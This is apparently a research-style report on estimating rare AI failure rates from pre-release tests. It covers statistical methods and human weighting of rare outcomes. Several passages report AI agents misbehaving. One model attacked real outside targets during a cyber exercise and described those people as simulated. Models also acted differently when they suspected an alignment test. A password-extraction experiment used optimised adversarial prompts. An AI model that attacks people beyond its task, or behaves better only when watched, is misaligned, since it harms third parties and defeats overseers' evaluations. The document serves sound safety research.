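The 21% rate is nearly 5,000 times the 4.3 per 100,000 implied by Anthropic's July review of its own cybersecurity tests. The two organisations used different models and exercises and counted different things. Anthropic also had not meant to give its agents any internet access.

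The rate for Mythos 5 changed again when AISI moved to simulated tests, which could not harm anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios resembling the incident and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside target in 60% of runs. Each scenario opened with a summary of earlier, unsuccessful attempts at the exercise, which may have pushed the model towards less legitimate methods. To use any of these figures, a developer has to say which test conditions its own users will share.

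### Kinds of use that the tests leave out

The failure rate in real use is an average over everything people do with a system, weighted by how often they do it. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of use that accounts for one in 1,000 real uses, and the system fails in 20% of those uses and never in any others. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, which is above the break-even rate in the worked example. The developer would see no failures in testing, whether they did 500 runs or 5 million.

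Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the tests to real use, a test result with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use, because the failures could all come from kinds of input that the tests hardly cover. Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, while the benchmark writers were trying to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for checking how well they succeeded.

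Published attacks have got around refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language or in a role-play. A model that refuses every prompt on a benchmark may therefore have learned to refuse only the benchmark's phrasings. It may also pass because the test questions were in its training data, a problem that Anthropic's November paper also raises.

OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It says that better results on those tests went along with safer behaviour in real use, and concludes that tests should match the length of real runs as well as their content.

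Longer runs are more likely to fail because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, independently of the others, the failure rate is 0.02% for a 20-step run and about 2% for a 2,000-step run. Testing 500 of the short runs would provide very little evidence about the long ones.

Testers can also try to reproduce real use before release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, compares forecasts from simulated use with the rates of misbehaviour that OpenAI later observed. It focuses on categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these, the simulation's forecast was closer to the observed rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than the rate from a set of challenging prompts in all 4 comparisons.

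This is encouraging, but a method no better than the previous model's rates would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time by luck. Simulation also makes a sample more representative but not larger. The developer in the worked example would still need about 20,000 clean runs to get the upper bound down to break-even.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with realistic tasks can mislead if the model works out that it is being tested. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how its work is graded or overseen "metagaming" when that lies outside the task itself. It found that metagaming in o3 and newer models increased during some of the training meant to make them more capable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) add in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests,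 which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and never fails when it does. Only the other 50 of the 500 runs in the worked example would be evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.6% to 5.8%. If the model recognised every test, the 500 runs would provide no evidence about real use. A positive control would reveal the problem only if the reference model recognised tests just as often.

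Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness that bias the measured failure rate in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought people could be hurt, so the test overstates the rate. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave unusually well, so the test understates it.

Their results show how hard it is to correct for either. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked outside targets in the same scenarios, but were also much more likely to suspect a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, and still tried to deliver an attack in 32%. It is unclear what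 it would have done on the real internet.

The researchers detected this awareness mainly from the models' written reasoning. A model could recognise a test without writing that it had, so these figures may be too low.

Developers can't reliably predict how a model will act by asking it what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often when allowed to continue the task.

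Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer than it is. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) sets out three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for misbehaviour. RBC-Ukraine's summary of the post reports that models with higher rates of metagaming heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the tests were too pessimistic about that behaviour in those models. OpenAI also cautions that adversarial audits do not show how often the problems they find occur in real use.

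A developer who knows only that a model recognised a test therefore can't tell which way to adjust the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated.

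## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, but some come much closer to failing than others. Researchers use this information in two ways. One is to measure how likely each test query is to produce a failure, then extrapolate to the worse queries that a released system will receive. The other is to deliberately make failures more likely, count them, and adjust the estimated rate to account for the increase.

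### Elicitation probabilities

Since a model's answers vary, the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer the next time. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single sampled answer to it exhibits the failure. The failure rate in the worked example is the average elicitation probability over all the queries that users send.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but the model gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the result for one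 wording does not reliably predict the results for similar ones.

To measure a probability near 0.0001 by repetition, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to a single query, and doing this for 500 queries would take millions of runs. If the failure is one exact piece of text, the tester can instead work out its probability without generating any answers, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word.

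### Extrapolating to the worst query

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use elicitation probabilities to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least that high: 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
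4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Anthropic assumes the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. It chose that type by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and because the forecasts often worked.

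Suppose the developer in the worked example measures 500 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.0001. Drawing the line through only these two points keeps the arithmetic short and gives a = −8.0 and b = −21.7.

| Number of queries | Score ψ | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 500 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
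| 5,000 | −1.65 | 0.0056 |
| 50,000 | −1.36 | 0.021 |
| 500,000 | −1.07 | 0.054 |
| 5,000,000 | −0.78 | 0.11 |

No test query failed more than once in 1,000 tries, but the forecast is that the worst of half a million queries will fail about once in 18 tries. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. It would be 0.025 if the tenth-highest value had been 0.0002, and 0.096 if that value had been 0.00005. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

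The release decision depends on the average failure rate across queries, not the rate for the worst query. Under the fitted line, the top 2% of queries add about 0.00001 to the average. The other 98% have elicitation probabilities below 0.0001, so they add at most 0.0001. The total is at most about 0.00011, which is below the break-even rate of 0.00015, so releasing is the better choice if the line holds and real queries resemble the tested ones. Supporting the same decision by counting failures would have taken 20,000 runs without a failure, each on a different query.

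Anthropic also forecasts the probability of at least one failure in n queries. This probability is useful for harms where even one occurrence is too many. It doesn't help with the worked example, because a million uses would almost certainly produce at least one catastrophe at the break-even rate, and even at a tenth of that rate.

### How close the forecasts came

Anthropic tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models and their base versions. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal model to all the test queries instead of only the top ten.

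The next table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal model's were too low in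 72%. Forecasts that are too low make a system look safer than it is.

Most of these tests took the shortcut of checking for one exact text. Anthropic also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the lowest nonzero rate that can be measured with 100 answers is 1%, so this test covered much more common failures than the others. 75% of the time, the forecasts also correctly predicted when the worst query would fail more than half the time.

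The deployments that Anthropic simulated were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. A million uses is 2,000 times larger than a test of 500 queries, and a service with a billion queries a day is much larger still. Anthropic expects the method to extend to such scales, but checking this would require tests of that size, which the method is meant to replace.

### When the tail does not follow the line

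Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyze the forecast's errors in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The method assumes that the tail becomes a straight line far enough out, and that the test set is large enough to reach that part of the tail. Even when both assumptions hold, fitting a line to ten noisy points makes the forecast too high on average, which errs on the safe side. In the example above, the typical overshoot at 50,000 queries would turn a true value of about 0.009 into a forecast of 0.021.

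The dangerous error happens when real use contains a rare kind of query with a high failure rate and the test set contains none. If a share ε of queries is of this kind, the probability that m test queries miss it and N real queries include it is approximately

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

Suppose a kind of query makes up one in 5,000. The probability that it is absent from 500 test queries but appears in a million uses is 90%. If the system always fails on these queries, they alone put the failure rate above break-even. When the test misses them, the ten highest test scores contain no information about them, so fitting more points or a different curve would not help.

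Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case to see how large the misses would be. They told a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but about 0.3% contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model. They used 44 prompts to forecast the worst of 891 others. The typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) was a factor of about 57. In three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, it was a factor of about 12.

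In one illustrative case with simpler prompts, the forecast was that the worst prompt would draw out the password 35% of the time, but it did so 93% of the time. These experiments show how far off a forecast can be when a hidden kind of query exists, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose the proportions so that the test set would usually miss the dangerous prompts.

They also used 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, to forecast results for 50,000, using measures such as reply length and a toxicity score. The forecasts ranged from too low, as if the deployment had been half its real size, to too high, as if it had been twelve times larger. Several were too high because the measure had a maximum value and the extrapolated line continued past it. None of these measures is close to a catastrophe, so the errors for serious failures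 could be quite different.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail is easier to forecast. This cut the typical forecast error on the small model to less than a factor of two, but the three runs on the larger model improved much less. The training also included prompts of the rare kind, so it provides little reassurance about a kind of query nobody thought to include.

### Importance sampling

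Testers can also make failures more common on purpose. In importance sampling, they draw answers from a steered version of the system that fails more often. They then give each failure a weight, which is its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the steered one. For k answers x₁ to x_k,

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the answer under the original system, and Q is its probability under the steered one.

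Suppose the original system gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and steering raises this to 0.2. In 500 steered runs, the tester should see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 9% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million runs to be as precise.

Now suppose the system has a second harmful answer, also with probability 0.0001, and that steering towards the first lowers the second's probability to one in a million. The true failure rate is 0.0002, above break-even. But the tester has only a 0.05% chance of seeing the second answer in 500 steered runs, so the estimate will almost always be about 0.0001, below break-even. When the second answer does appear, it will have a weight of 100 and add 0.2 to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, meaning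 that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will probably get an estimate that is about half the true rate and looks precise.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several more common ones. If a run has to pass level 1, then level 2 and so on before it fails, then

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level)

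Suppose an agent can wipe a company's records only by gaining administrator access, opening the records system, writing a delete command and running it. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and 100 of them gain access. The tester discards the rest, copies the 100 until there are 1,000 again, and lets each copy continue at random. If a tenth of the runs pass each of the four steps, the estimated probability that a run wipes the records is 0.1^4 = 0.0001.

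This takes 4,000 partial runs. In the ideal case, where the copies soon become independent of each other, the standard error is about 19% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 complete runs for the same precision.

The calculation is like the one for the milestone tests described earlier, except that each level starts from a state an agent actually reached. If a run finds a password that makes every later step easy, its copies keep the password, so the later probabilities reflect that advantage.

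The tester needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. If an agent wipes the records with one mistaken command, without passing through the intermediate levels, the tester has no higher-scoring runs to select beforehand. Splitting would find such failures no faster than plain sampling.

### Methods for language models

The methods published in 2026 differ mainly in what they steer. Angell and colleagues steer the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They compare activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. They also mix in the original model so that no answer becomes impossible. With 1,000 steered samples per query, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 unsteered samples. This check is weak at the lowest failure rates because, at a rate of 0.0001, 10,000 unsteered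 samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

Kim and colleagues instead choose questions that are more likely to make the model fail. They fill templates of school maths problems with different names and numbers, see which values occur in the failures, and sample those values more often. This works because failures cluster around certain values. In one template, the fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b. The method needs only the model's answers, so an outside tester could use it. But it also needs some failures to start from, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template where they saw too few. After 500 runs without a failure, the developer in the worked example would not know which values to sample more often.

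In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to remove that requirement. They train the model until the event becomes common, using a substitute signal that changes smoothly, so they don't need examples of the event itself. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, which prevents a few answers from getting enormous weights in the estimate. After training, 128 samples from the small model GPT-2 were enough to estimate rates below one in ten million to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions.

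Wu and Hilton introduced a related problem, low-probability estimation, which fixes the output word and varies the input. They asked how often one particular word would be a model's top choice for the next word, given random inputs. One of their methods, importance sampling over inputs, often finds no input that triggers the rarest words and then estimates their probability as zero. Another method splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 1,000 recordings into a million combinations. This method assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

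In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply multilevel splitting to the activations. Their method had less bias than the recombination method. It also had smaller errors on two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could perform better.

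The same choice arises in the worked example. If the true failure rate is 0.00005 and the developer overestimates it tenfold, it will hold the system back and forgo 100 million units per million uses. If the true rate is 0.0005 and the developer underestimates it tenfold, it will release the system and lose 350 million units per million uses.

| Method | Access needed | Failure rates tested | Compared with | Saving over plain sampling |
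|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Activations and output probabilities | Around 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 plain samples per query | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers only | About 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | Results for all inputs in each template | Up to 156 times fewer runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Independent reference probabilities | Over 800 times on average for the rarest events, including training |
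| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ | Reference rates for single words | Ranked by error instead |

The savings are not directly comparable, because any good method saves more as the event gets rarer. If Kim and colleagues' best saving held at a failure rate of 0.00001, the 10 million runs they calculate for plain sampling would fall to about 64,000. That would be feasible for short questions but probably not for agents that work for hours.

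The lowest estimated rates are also for the events that are easiest to verify. Yang and colleagues reached their largest savings on events such as the presence of a particular word, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. These tests have not yet shown that the same precision is possible for a leading AI agent whose failure only a skilled grader would recognise.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate failure rates without building a steered model. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at set points. At each pause, they use the model's internal activations to sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely each seems to end in failure. They then copy answers in the sparse groups and drop some from the crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example,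 if a group of two answers carries 2% of the weight and is expanded to 50, each answer then carries 0.04%. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but poor groups make it less precise.

### Failures of a kind nobody has specified

All of these methods require the failure to be defined in advance, so a precise estimate of how often an agent wipes a company's records doesn't show how often it emails them to a stranger. The straight-line forecast also assumes that unseen queries fail for much the same reasons as the worst tested ones. Importance sampling assumes that steering hasn't made some other failure rarer, and splitting works well only if the score rises on the way to every important failure.

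Liu and colleagues' method is the best suited to a change in the definition of failure. Its answers come from the original model, each with a known weight, so a developer can later regrade the stored answers for a new kind of failure and get an unbiased estimate of its rate. The developer still has to think of the new failure, and the estimate may be very imprecise because the sampling concentrated on a different one.

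A different approach is to estimate how likely the next run is to show a kind of failure that has not appeared before. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it, the estimate is the share of observations that occur exactly once in the sample:

estimated probability of a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once / n

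Suppose 460 of 500 runs are clean and the other 40 contain minor failures of twelve kinds, five of which appear only once. The estimated probability that the next run shows a new kind of failure is 5/500, or 1%. This works because, if we set aside each run in turn, only the five with one-off failures would show a kind absent from the other 499.

In the worked example, no failure of any kind appeared, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is no more informative than the count of failures. The upper bound of 0.6% still applies to the combined rate of all failures the grader could recognise. Good–Turing becomes useful when testers also record milder failures.

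General guarantees for small samples are weak. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out a limit on how far the probability of unseen kinds can exceed its average over repeated samples. The chance of exceeding that average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of runs. With 500 runs and this bound set at 5%, ε is 0.077, about 500 times the break-even rate. Reducing ε to 0.00015 would take about 133 million runs.

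*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI tests. It presents an upper bound on the probability of an unseen kind of failure and compares it with Good–Turing bounds. The new bound stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop, even if they extend the test after seeing the results. In experiments, it also held when one session contained several kinds of failure.

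The tester still has to decide what counts as a new kind of failure, and that choice can change the estimate. If four of the five one-off failures in the example involved deleting files, the tester could count them as one kind seen four times, and the estimate would fall from 1% to 0.2%. In one version of the test, this decision is automatic. A description of each failure is turned into numbers, and the failure counts as new if it isn't similar enough to any earlier one.

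The estimate also leaves out how harmful the new kind of failure would be. A 1% chance of a new formatting error counts the same as a 1% chance of a new way to wipe a company's records.

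## How people weigh rare outcomes they have sampled

A developer with 500 clean runs, or with an estimate from one of the methods above, still has to decide what to do. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have studied a simple version of this decision by comparing people who learn about lotteries by sampling them with people who are told the odds. The two groups often choose differently when one of the outcomes is rare, and researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

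The usual account of choices from description is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability, and they give small probabilities too much weight. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* gives one of their examples, a hypothetical choice between a sure loss of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options have the same expected loss, but only 20% of people took the gamble. Researchers infer decision weights from such choices, so someone can overweight an outcome even when they know its probability.

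In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev found the opposite pattern. Their participants chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3, and the other paid 4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Sixty-three percent chose the risky button, whereas 20% had chosen the same gamble when Kahneman and Tversky stated its odds. Barron and Erev's participants behaved as if the chance of getting nothing were smaller than it was. But they also chose many times instead of once, and the repetition alone might have changed their choices.

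### Told the odds or left to sample

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) replaced repeated choices with a single one. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa problems with two options each. Half the students saw the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half pressed two buttons as often as they liked to sample outcomes, then made one choice for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 students in each group answered each problem.

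The next table shows how many chose the first option listed, which always has the slightly better expected value.

| Choice | Told the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
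| 2.5% chance of 32, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference was in the direction expected if people underweight rare outcomes after sampling, and all but the one in the second row were statistically significant.

The third problem most resembles a release decision because it sets a small certain loss against a rare large one. When students knew the odds, 64% accepted the sure loss of 3. After sampling, only 28% did. If losses count in proportion to their size, this problem also has a break-even probability of 3/32, or 9.4%, and the sure loss is the better option whenever the chance of losing 32 is higher than that. The true chance was 10%, so a student who gave it only slightly too little weight would have taken the gamble. The large change in choices therefore doesn't imply a large change in weight.

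The students' samples explain much of the change. Students clicked a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from the risky button in the third problem has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Twelve of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Of the other thirteen, seven (54%) accepted the sure loss, not far from the 64% among students who knew the odds. These groups are very small, and the students chose when to stop sampling, so the twelve may have differed from the thirteen in other ways.

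Samplers saw the rare event less often than expected in 78% of cases across all the problems. This is a general property of small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a lottery with a 10% event, they should see it twice on average. But about 392 will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it three times or more. The average is still two, because the people who see too many make up for the larger number who see too few.

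The imbalance is much greater for rarer events. Suppose 1,000 developers each run 500 tests on a system with a failure rate of 0.0002, just above the break-even rate in the worked example. About 905 of them will see no failures. The other 95 will see at least one, so their observed failure rate will be at least 0.002, ten times the true rate. If each developer chose whichever option looked better in their own sample, the 905 would release a system that loses money and the 95 would hold it back.

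### How large the gap is

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets in which people sampled outcomes for free before choosing. The data contained about 45,000 choices from experience, made after sampling, and 31,000 from description, made after being told the odds. People who were told the odds chose as if they overweighted the rare event 9.7 percentage points more often than people who sampled. On a second measure, which compares choices with the predictions of prospect theory, the gap was 13.4 points.

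The gap of 36 points in the 2004 study was therefore unusually large. But the average combines types of problem with very different gaps. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly vanished on the first measure and shrank on the second. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between two risky options, so their designs may have influenced this result.

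If not releasing has a fixed value, as in the worked example, deciding whether to release looks like a choice between a risky option and a safe one. But a developer who sees serious risks in delay is choosing between two risky options, and the evidence for a gap in such choices is much weaker.

The gap also shrank as people worked through more problems, but tying their pay to their choices made no detectable difference. In some studies the gap reversed. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) cites work by Glöckner and colleagues in which people appeared to overweight rare events more after sampling than after reading the odds.

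### Samples that miss the event

The 2004 results led to a dispute about whether people who sample treat rare events differently at all. In 2006, Fox and Hadar argued that the gap could come entirely from sampling error. Suppose someone facing the third problem sees the loss of 32 once in 20 draws, a frequency of 5%. She overweights it, as prospect theory predicts, and acts as if it were 8%. Because 8% is still below the break-even probability of 9.4%, she takes the gamble. An observer who knows the true probability is 10% would conclude that she underweights rare events.

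Fox and Hadar reanalysed the 2004 data using the frequencies each student had seen. According to Cubitt and colleagues, prospect theory's usual weights then explained the choices reasonably well. Explaining the choices didn't require a special way of weighing experience, because the students' samples already made the rare events look rarer than they were.

Sampling error does not appear to be the only cause of the gap. In 2009, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart removed it by making people sample every outcome in exact proportion to its probability, and a gap of 18.7 points remained in one experiment and 22.7 in another. Other researchers tried different ways of reducing sampling error, and Wulff and colleagues list the gaps that were left.

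| What the researchers did | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Paid more, so that people sampled more | 13 |
| Required large samples, such as 100 draws | 14.8 to 19.8 |
| Showed every outcome in exact proportion | 18.7 and 22.7 |
| Steered the draws towards the true proportions | 4.1 and 26.1 |
| Told one group what another group had sampled | 4.8 and 10 |
| Counted only samples that matched the true odds | 3.5 |

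The weighted average is 14.8 points, which is larger than the overall gap of 9.7. But most studies that fixed the sample used a risky and a safe option, for which the ordinary gap is about 20. Comparisons across studies are rough because the methods have side effects. For example, if a sampler saw only zeros from one button and threes from the other, someone told about that sample has to choose between 0 and 3. Both people will pick the 3, so the gap disappears for a trivial reason.

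Wulff and colleagues also found 3,681 samples in their own data in which the observed frequency was within a tenth of the true one. Choices based on these samples still showed a gap, which appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to check separately. They conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

Cubitt and colleagues separated the possible causes within one experiment. They showed 198 people virtual decks of cards whose colours determined a prize, and asked them to choose between a draw from the deck and a certain sum. There were five versions:

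- Participants read the percentage of each colour.
- They saw all 40 cards one by one, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record on the screen when they chose.
- They saw all 40 cards and knew it was the whole deck, but had no record.
- They saw all 40 cards and had a record, but didn't know that it was the whole deck.
- They saw only 18 cards, with a record.

Comparing versions that differ in one respect isolates the effect of the format, memory, ambiguity or a biased sample. Overall, people who sampled were 9.35 points less likely to choose as if they overweighted rare events, a difference almost the same as the average in the meta-analysis. When the researchers tested each cause separately, only samples in which the rare card appeared less often than expected had a significant effect, and it was large.

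This supports Fox and Hadar, but it doesn't rule out smaller causes. Each version had only about 40 participants, so a real difference of a few points could easily have gone undetected. The measured gap also widened a little with each feature of experience the researchers added, though none of those increases was significant by itself.

### Recency

People might also give too much weight to what they saw last. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so this would reduce its influence even in a large sample. To test this, Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half. The averages in the earlier half predicted 59% of the final choices, and those in the later half predicted 75%.

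Later studies disagreed about whether recent draws count more. Of the 21 results that Wulff and colleagues gathered, ten showed recency, nine showed no effect of order, and two showed that early draws counted more. In the pooled data, later draws predicted choices better when people decided for themselves when to stop, but order made no difference when the experimenter set the number of draws, which may explain the disagreement.

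So recency may not be caused by memory. Someone who keeps clicking until one button seems clearly better stops because of her last few draws. Those draws will therefore agree with her choice even if she remembers the whole sequence perfectly. Wulff and colleagues showed that stopping rules of this kind can produce recency, though they don't regard the question as settled. Fixing the number of runs in advance keeps the upper confidence bound valid, and a developer who does so should also be less prone to this effect than a tester who stops when she feels satisfied.

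### The weight given to a known frequency

The remaining possibility is that people see the right frequency and know it, but weigh it differently from the same number when they read it. *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, by Hertwig and Erev, reports that people generally do know the frequency. In studies that asked samplers how often a rare event had occurred, their estimates were accurate or slightly too high.

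Researchers disagree about whether people underweight or overweight rare outcomes they have sampled. Underweighting appeared in 12 of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues compare, and overweighting in 14. The other six fell in between or were inconclusive. The studies used different procedures and estimated the weights in different ways, so some disagreement was likely.

Cubitt and colleagues found that people overweighted rare outcomes both when they read the odds and when they sampled the outcomes themselves, once the sample was accurate. The exception was the rarest event, a single card in the deck of 40. People who had seen every card but had no record gave it less weight than people who had read the odds. This is only one comparison among many, but it most resembles the case of someone who saw a very rare failure once and has to remember it.

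The clearest evidence for a difference in weighting comes from experiments that changed how people grouped the outcomes. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) describes work by Fox and colleagues on bets on a twelve-sided die. In one version, people read that the bet paid $150 if the die landed on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, and they chose as prospect theory predicts. In the other, people read a table with a separate line for each of the twelve faces, ten of which paid nothing. Although they had not sampled any outcomes, their preferences reversed and looked like those of people who had.

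Fox and colleagues also had people sample coloured cards and told them only afterwards what each colour paid. These people had to think about each colour as a group, and they chose much like people who had read the odds.

How people search can have a similar influence. De Palma and colleagues report that people who often switch between two options tend to choose the one that wins more individual rounds. Someone who chooses this way counts a loss of 32 as one lost round, the same as a loss of 4. People who draw several times from one option before moving to the other pay more attention to the size of the rare outcome.

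If the same is true of test results, a log with 499 lines marked "pass" and one marked "fail" would probably influence a reader less than the sentence "the system wiped a customer's records in 1 of 500 runs", even though both contain the same information.

### Repeated choice and a few remembered cases

In the version of the task where every click pays out, each choice also gives participants information they can use in the next one. Some experimenters also show participants what the other button would have paid, so they learn about both buttons from every click.

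Erev describes an experiment in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They knew these odds throughout. In the first five trials, without feedback, 51% chose the sure loss. From the sixth trial on, they saw the outcome of each option, and after five trials with feedback they took the gamble 65% of the time. The two options have the same expected loss, so neither choice is a mistake, but people moved towards the gamble within a few trials of seeing that it usually led to no loss.

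Hertwig and Erev point out that rare events still have too little influence on people's choices after a hundred trials in which they see the results of both options, so a shortage of information can't explain the effect. They suggest that people draw on only a few past cases when they choose, even if they have seen many. A competition to predict such choices produced similar accounts. In all the leading models, people recall about five experiences with each option and pick the one that did better in those five.

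Erev gives the arithmetic behind this explanation. More than half of all samples of size k will contain no event of probability p if

k < ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

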